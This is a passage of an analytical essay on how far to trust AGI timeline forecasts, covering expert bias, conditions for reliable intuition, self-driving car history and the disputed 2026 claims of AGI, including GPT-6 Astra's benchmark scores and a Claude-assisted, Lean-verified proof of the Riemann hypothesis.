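To estimate the size of this effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which people answer whether or not they have anything striking to say. The median dates from the surveys were later by less than a decade. The early history fits this pattern. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that only one of the 63 experts in Michie's survey expected adult-level AI within ten years, which was roughly the forecast *Life* had attributed to Minsky two years before.

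Both estimates are about a decade old. Many people now work in AI because it pays well, which should weaken the selection for optimism, though companies that aim at AGI probably still attract optimists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concluded that selection and publication were the only plausible sources of substantial bias, and that the predictions might still be fairly informative.

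There is little evidence for the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. If this were true, a 70-year-old would expect AI much sooner than a 30-year-old would. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI, so age explains about 0.03% of the variation. The law may hold better for predictions of mind uploading, which might save people from dying. Pattie Maes first noticed the pattern in forecasts of uploading, but nobody kept her data.

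This is some evidence against wishful thinking in general, as is the fact that many people with very short timelines fear AGI. But someone can dread AGI and still enjoy the thought of living at a decisive moment in history.

### What a speaker gains from optimism

A company that persuades investors AGI is near can raise money for more computers. It can also recruit researchers who want to be there when it happens, and the share prices of its backers and suppliers may rise. AI Impacts mentions self-serving bias as a possible cause of predictions that AGI will arrive early, but doesn't estimate the size of the bias.

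Incentives don't always favour early dates. Michie's respondents had reason to sound cautious in 1972, when their funding was under threat. Well-known critics of AI have incentives too, because they have a reputation to protect and perhaps a book to sell.

A motive makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Altman had commercial reasons to say in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, whether or not it did. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company knows how to build AGI, and that its chief executive would claim this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The claim should raise the listener's estimate to only 27%. If an independent scientist would make the same claim 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, her claim should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%.

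The executive's claim is still weak evidence that what it says is true, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason to believe the opposite. Incentives also can't explain why people who share them disagree. Altman and Hassabis both run laboratories that benefit from excitement about AGI, yet Hassabis firmly rejected the suggestion that the world had already passed AGI.

### When experts judge well

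Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but after working together for several years they agreed on most points. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that people develop reliable intuition when their surroundings contain cues that predict what happens next and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

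Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The babies showed early signs of infection, and the nurses had seen many babies and soon found out which ones were ill. Long-term political forecasters don't meet the conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for about fifteen years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the difficulty of the task rather than to the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex to predict.

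Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that good judgement depends on the task as well as the person. He found that livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and poorly at others. For example, an auditor may be expert at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals.

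AI researchers are probably no exception. The conditions for good judgement look very different for three questions that a researcher might answer:

| Condition | Will this change improve the model? | What will the top benchmark score be next year? | When will AGI arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the answer | Hours to months | A year | Unknown, perhaps decades |
| Attempts in a career | Hundreds | A few dozen | None completed so far |
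| Agreement on the outcome | Usually | Usually | Unlikely without an agreed definition |
| Similar past cases | Many | Some | None |

Armstrong and colleagues checked AGI timelines against Shanteau's full list of task characteristics and found only one clearly favourable feature, which is that people expect forecasters to make some errors. They consider the lack of feedback especially serious. A researcher who predicted in 2010 that AGI would arrive by 2030 still doesn't know whether the method behind that date was any good.

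The researcher does get plenty of feedback on other tasks, which can make them overconfident about long-term forecasts. Kahneman noticed that finance professionals and intelligence analysts gain confidence from their short-term successes and carry it over to long-term judgements, where they have little skill. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, may have made this mistake in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was an expert on what networks could learn from images, but not on the rest of a radiologist's job, and nine years later radiologists were still in high demand.

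A forecaster's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. For example, ten rising benchmark scores may amount to little more than one reason to expect AGI if all ten tests consist of short tasks that a computer can grade.

Feedback can even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands, and so infected the patients himself. An AI company could similarly fool itself if it trained a model on problems resembling a test and then took the higher score as confirmation that the model was becoming more generally intelligent.

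Simple mechanical rules often beat professional judgement, but they need a body of similar cases and an outcome that can be measured, and AGI provides neither. In a review of 136 studies, cited by Kahneman and Klein, such rules did better than professionals in about half the studies and clearly worse in only eight.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", work that will succeed if people put in enough effort, from "insight", which requires an idea nobody has had yet. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, at least for projects they aren't directly involved in. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture, requires insight, so nobody can say when it will happen. An insider's experience of running projects therefore helps predict when AGI will arrive only if the remaining work is grind, and optimists and sceptics disagree about whether it is.

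### Climbing a hill to reach the sky

Bar-Hillel, who had watched machine translation stall, called one common mistake the "first step fallacy". *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) describes it as treating limited early success as a valid basis for predicting eventual success. Early progress does not guarantee that continuing with the same approach will reach the goal.

The fallacy may be appealing because people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing, a habit Kahneman and Klein describe. For example, people told that a student read fluently at the age of four guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. It is very hard to estimate how much of general intelligence is left to build, so people may instead judge how impressive the latest system is, which is easy, and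 mistake that for an answer to the harder question.

Early success can be good evidence that a goal is close if you know the total distance and that your route leads there. A marathon runner who has covered 30 kilometres knows that about 12 remain. A climber who doesn't know how far away the goal is, or whether this hill leads to it, has no basis for such an estimate. AI researchers are somewhere in between. The same training method has worked on many different kinds of task, but nobody knows how many kinds there are or how hard the last ones will be.

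Dreyfus went much further and wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI. That doesn't follow from the fallacy, which only shows that early success doesn't guarantee eventual success. His timing was also unlucky, because in the same year a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom that led to today's language models.

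### How far a perfect test drive is from a finished product

Self-driving cars are a useful case because insiders gave dates that we can now check. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's prediction was about three years too early for people there and much more than that for nearly everyone else. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla had no robotaxi service at the end of 2020. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi work of its subsidiary Cruise in 2024, after spending billions of dollars.

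Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled riding around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. But impressive demonstrations were already decades old. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986.

Karpathy attributes the delay to what he calls a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. Getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does going from there to 99.9%, because each step means handling rarer situations. If a product needs five nines (99.999%), the demonstration seems nine-tenths finished but represents only a fifth of the work. Karpathy thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years. This is one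 engineer's rule of thumb, but it shows how a competent person can see a perfect drive and still misjudge the remaining time by many years.

Waymo has since added many nines of reliability. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That means Waymo completes 99.9999% of its miles without an injury crash. These are the company's own figures, and it has a strong interest in good results, but it compares its record with police data and publishes an update each quarter.

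The service has also grown quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Three of those markets, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, opened in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

But the cars still can't go everywhere. Waymo enlarges its service area piece by piece, and the October expansion described in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) was big news for the industry. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000. The economics are also uncertain. California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September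 2026, a record for the state, but *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles. Human taxi drivers cover many empty miles too, so this is only partly a problem with driverless cars.

In 2025 Karpathy said that self-driving was "nowhere near done", citing the small number of cars, the high costs and the staff who assist the cars remotely. He admitted that he was guessing about how Waymo works. His remark about the number of cars quickly became outdated, but he is still right by his own standard, which is a world where people no longer need a driving licence. The cars now complete hundreds of thousands of trips a week, which weakens the sceptics' argument that the safety figures can be dismissed because a parked car is also perfectly safe.

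Patel questioned how much we can learn about AGI from the history of self-driving. He suggested that much of the delay came from teaching cars basic perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. Modern AI models already have some of both. Using one in a new occupation might therefore be more like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much the models provide without further work, and said they still had many gaps.

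The comparison probably works best for jobs in which rare mistakes do serious harm and are hard to catch. Karpathy includes serious software engineering among them because one error can expose the personal data of millions of people. The comparison works less well for jobs in which someone can easily check the output, such as drafting a letter. AGI would have to do both kinds of job, so impressive performance on the second kind is weak evidence of how soon it could take over the first.

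### Insiders who thought their own success was remote

Wilbur Wright made the opposite mistake. In 1901 the brothers' new glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from the published tables, and he told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. We know about his forecast from a speech he gave in 1908, when the story made their success sound more remarkable, so the exact figure may be exaggerated.

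The physicist Enrico Fermi was similarly doubtful about a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. According to his colleague Leo Szilard, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" in 1939 and said this meant 10% when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. In December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Only Wright's forecast was clearly wrong. An event with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so a single success doesn't prove that Fermi's estimate was bad. If Fermi made a mistake, it was treating 10% as small enough to dismiss.

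People remember both stories because the two men succeeded. Many other inventors must have despaired of their projects and been right, but nobody quotes them, so an insider's doubts are not a sign that success is close. The stories do show that AGI doesn't have to be far away just because some of the people building it think so. Like overconfident researchers, Wright judged the remaining distance by his latest result, which in his case was bad.

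### What insiders know that others don't

Insiders have some advantages. They see results before publication, and they know which ideas failed, even when nobody announced it, and how much computing power their company has ordered. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so some of its staff could have corrected the researchers in Grace's 2022 survey who predicted that milestones would come years later than they did.

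That seven-month lead would have helped much more with forecasts for 2023 than with predicting the date of AGI. Insiders can also choose what to reveal, so the public tends to hear about a promising unreleased result sooner than about an abandoned project. Still, their knowledge helps somewhat with near-term forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did.

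In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews argues more broadly for trusting this community. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference where people worried about powerful AI, and he wrote that they were being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. He now says he was plainly wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it, and he distrusted any argument that required much imagination about the future.

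He also points to more specific forecasts. At the end of 2024, the analysts Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, and their main error was underestimating revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion.

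This is good evidence against dismissing such people, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Spending shows what investors believe, and Cotra and Wildeford were forecasting only one year ahead. Matthews also chose his examples after seeing who had succeeded, and he now works for a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk. Members of the same wider community had earlier made much worse forecasts, including the Singularity Institute's guess of superhuman AI by about 2010. Matthews himself mentions the poor record of the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1990s.

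Many of the people Matthews credits weren't conventional insiders in 2015. Amanda Askell, who went on to shape the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, was doing a doctorate in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris, who later founded an AI safety organisation, was a software engineer at PayPal. Most computer scientists at the time didn't expect deep learning to get as far as it has, so a journalist who deferred to established experts would have made the same mistake as him.

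## Do the results of 2026 show that AGI has arrived or is close?

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

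AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester agrees with Huang's conclusion but thinks his statement sounded more like marketing than measurement.

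Brockman did give a reason that other people can test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he thought it particularly important that Astra can operate a user's computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed.

### Astra and the tests that researchers had proposed

The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's research conference and journal, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities.

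The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, the Turing test, which Alan Turing called the Imitation Game, and the Lovelace Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something its designers can't explain by its design. Language models may pass too easily, because their developers can't trace most outputs, including silly mistakes, back through the parameters. A pass may therefore show only how little the developers understand.

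Other proposed tests require a physical body. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra is software, so someone would have to connect it to a robot before it could take this test or much of Nilsson's employment test.

Astra has a long list of benchmark scores. OpenAI reported most of them itself, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation measured the two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

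| Benchmark | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle environments | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software engineering and system administration | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard exam questions | 57.2% |
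| AutomationBench | Business tasks across several applications | 41.4% |

Nobody had agreed on a pass mark for AGI on any of these benchmarks, so the results at the top of this table can't be read as passes or those at the bottom as failures. A score of 41.4% would be poor if office workers get 95% and impressive if they get 30%.

Still, the table doesn't support Brockman's reason very well. Astra may well fill out forms at superhuman speed, but an employer also needs the forms to be right. Astra fails more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and more than half of those on AutomationBench, which are close to the work he described.

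Independent results were mixed too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra a score of 61 on its general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ranked lower than Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. On software engineering, however, it needed about a third as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as Sol.

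### Why one model has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into small interactive environments, similar to video games, with no instructions in words. The agent has to explore, infer the goal, work out how its actions change the environment, and plan a way to win.

The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it takes. Suppose a person finishes a level in 40 actions, one agent needs 30, and another needs 4,000 because it tries nearly everything. A test that only counted finished levels would give both agents full marks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that action efficiency measures how much experience an agent needed, whereas most benchmarks that consider efficiency measure only the cost of computing. Measuring experience is sensible because people can often learn a new game from very little of it.

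Astra did very well by this measure. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that has an adapter to preserve OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next. A long game takes many requests, and without the adapter the model presumably has to reconstruct conclusions it reached a few moves earlier.

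The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they can't use the adapter. The higher score is a better measure of what OpenAI's whole system can do, and arguably a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves. But continual learning is much more than keeping a train of thought through one game. It would require Astra to get better at later games and stay better.

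OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model his organisation had ever tested, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize had taken the same position when it launched the benchmark, saying that saturation would not prove AGI.

Its reason is that the environments are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and everything the agent needs is inside the game. Neither is true for a manager who has to calm an angry customer. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that the benchmark measures how well a system reasons about new problems and adapts, which is only one part of general intelligence.

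A benchmark like this can be better evidence against AGI than for it. A system that couldn't learn simple new games would clearly lack an ability that people have. Astra's result removes that objection, at least for games of this kind, but it doesn't settle whether Astra has the other abilities that people have.

OpenAI's reporting of its results is also disputed. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and that OpenAI later changed Astra's published hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. The dispute matters less for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize ran itself, than for figures that only OpenAI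 has measured.

### Tests fixed in advance

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies without inventing facts
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
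5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
7. write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage regarded success at eight or more of their ten tasks as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the three tasks that involve prizes. A system that managed the other seven would still need to complete one of these three, which almost no human can do. Marcus can answer that he and Brundage fixed the list long before Astra existed, and neither Brockman nor Huang set criteria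 that early.

The bet is still open. The last task looks closest to done, because in 2026 AI models turned several very difficult arguments into computer-checked proofs. However, the task covers any proof from the literature. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the fourth task, but its games are much simpler than most commercial games.

The evidence on legal briefs is mixed. In OpenAI's launch announcement, a research head at the legal AI company Harvey compared Astra's approach to that of "a discerning lawyer". But Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol, while OpenAI's own tests measured 4.2%. The tests must differ greatly, and even the lower rate would be alarming if it applied to the cases cited in a brief.

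Hassabis has proposed a different test, the Einstein Test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915 (Free Press Journal, 2026). The cutoff would prevent the system from recalling the answer.

Nobody has announced that an AI has passed the test. Running it fairly would be hard, since a single later document in the training data could reveal the theory, and far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today. The test is also far too strict as a minimum for human-level intelligence, because only one person, Einstein, came up with the theory originally. It is useful as a test of originality, because Einstein had to find the right question as well as the answer, whereas a famous unsolved problem comes with the question already stated.

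### Navier–Stokes

The year's most striking results were in mathematics. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to model how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

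In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The institute's official wording allows a smooth outside force, so such a result can count. According to AGI Society, OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof and that Astra helped formalise and verify it.

AGI Society notes that abilities spread across several systems are not abilities of Astra, which complicates the claim that Astra is AGI. A company with one model that finds proofs, another that writes software and a third that drives cars may not have a general system.

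On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published similar results for related fluid equations. Buckmaster credited the basic idea of their programme to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, rather than to a language model. Hindustan Times reported that he also alleged an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The researcher called this false.

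On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on, so outsiders couldn't check the whole proof.

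### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made a second announcement that day, which overshadowed the first. He had, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The sum gives a finite value only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part 1/2.

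The zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating this count is off by at most about 1.1 million, roughly the square root of a trillion. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, and many had proved theorems that assume it.

Few people expected a proof so soon. In August Anthropic had asked an internal version of Claude to attempt the problem. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the problem was no closer to being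 solved than a week earlier.

On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Even then, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that the full hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast was still about 2035 just before the announcement. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

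This is another case of good forecasters underestimating AI in mathematics. It also brings AI much closer to "solving" mathematics, the one development that Ruthenis had said might upset his sceptical predictions.

### What the checkers certified

Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which mathematicians can write an argument so precisely that a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, endorsed a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement as certifying that "both the statement and the proof" are correct.

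The words "both the statement and the proof" matter, because a computer-checked proof can mislead in several ways.

The code might prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the claim as written, and a small change in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's claim exactly matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside the team had reported doing this check, but the joint statement reports it.

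An author can also slip in an unproven assumption. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. He found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that all 175,187 files compiled.

Finally, the checking software might have a bug. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), reported on 22 November that a few additional checks were still running and that no finished check had found an error.

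The checks also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the even broader versions that mathematicians have conjectured.

This is far better evidence than a company's own benchmark score because outsiders can check the proof on their own computers. Anthropic went public that same week, so it had an obvious interest in good news, but its motives can't affect whether the proof passes that check.

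### What Alpöge did, what Claude did and who understands it

Alpöge's account of the work is four pages long. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which helps prove a similar statement in a simpler setting where functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on something like differentiation, but whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary way.

Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where they might apply. In that setting, a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the missing technique. Claude then supplied crucial steps, including how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, it should have about $\sqrt{X}$ links, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. A longer chain strengthens the result in proportion to its length, but the errors grow with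 the square of the length, so an intermediate length works best.

He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

Alpöge chose the problem and the direction, and Claude seems to have done mathematics that he could not, so it would be wrong to credit the proof to either alone. However, Alpöge's letter is the only public account of how they divided the work, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Nobody has tested whether another mathematician with the same model would get nowhere, or would succeed without Alpöge's ideas.

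People trust the proof much more than they understand it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a complete account for human readers. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" but said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Early coverage mentioned a machine-written draft of 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later apologised and said the figure was a joke. According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the four-page account messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before releasing it.

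Five days after the release, Anthropic researchers published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written guides to both versions. Computational Complexity (2026) explains that mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to a human proof's length the "de Bruijn factor". Nobody can calculate it for this proof until somebody writes a human version.

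The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

The proof is just as relevant to AGI despite this, because a machine that solves a problem in a way people struggle to follow has still solved it. The proof also wasn't in any training data, so it is strong evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines can't handle sequences they haven't seen. They could reply that formal mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules, unlike the open environment that concerns them most.

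It is less clear whether the proof contains deep new concepts. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, though he thought people might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he said that the Riemann proof looked completely different at first glance. A model that never invented a new concept would still be extremely useful if it could combine thousands of existing results better than any person, but it wouldn't pass the Einstein Test.

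### Long tasks and the missing 30 percentage points

Outside mathematics, reliability is a bigger problem. METR's time horizon is usually quoted for a success rate of 50%, which few employers would accept. METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is much shorter. In its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but the example shows how far apart the two figures can be.

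Small errors adding up can't fully explain why the model succeeds less often on longer tasks. The longer task is about 10.7 times as long as the shorter one. If the model had an independent 80% chance of getting through each 27-minute stretch, it would complete the whole task only about 9% of the time ($0.8^{10.7}$), whereas METR estimates 50%.

So the model must often recover from its errors, or else some tasks must be easy for it and others hard, almost regardless of how long they take. The second possibility is the same unevenness seen in Astra's scores. If it is correct, an employer can't assume that a model that has just finished a four-hour job will manage a half-hour one.

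METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, as Ruthenis objected, so a model with a time horizon of several hours can't necessarily do several hours of a person's job.

### LeCun on driving and robots

After Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered on 22 November that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving". Level 5 means a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. According to NDTV (2026), he added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI companies have billions of hours of training data. He also said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training.

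Critics replied to LeCun that driverless cars already carry passengers and drive more safely than people. Waymo's record supports this, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can't drive. But Waymo operates only in chosen areas, so LeCun is right that level 5, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, doesn't exist.

Another critic objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That's true, so "20 hours" is misleading. But 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is only about 100,000 hours. If companies really have a billion hours of driving data or more, the machine still needs at least 10,000 times as much experience. This comparison leaves out the head start that evolution gave the teenager, though the genome is too small to contain much detailed knowledge of the world.

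LeCun's argument also has a weakness. The cars he mentions don't run on the model that Alpöge used, so their failures provide little evidence of what that model could learn to do. AGI Society's rule against pooling the successes of different systems should apply to their failures too. Neither OpenAI's definition nor Hassabis's requires AGI to have a body.

Other sceptics have been less specific. Walsh said he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. He may well be right, but he didn't name a task that it fails. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI because, she says, the term has no definition stable enough to test. If she is right, the evidence can't show that Astra isn't AGI either.

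### How optimists and sceptics read the same results

Optimists think the mathematics shows what the method can do once developers apply it fully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once hoped to build the technology and now fears it, wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He compared the result to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, made by a process that could go on to produce a weapon. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, was more cheerful, calling the development of the atomic bomb simple homework compared with the Riemann hypothesis.

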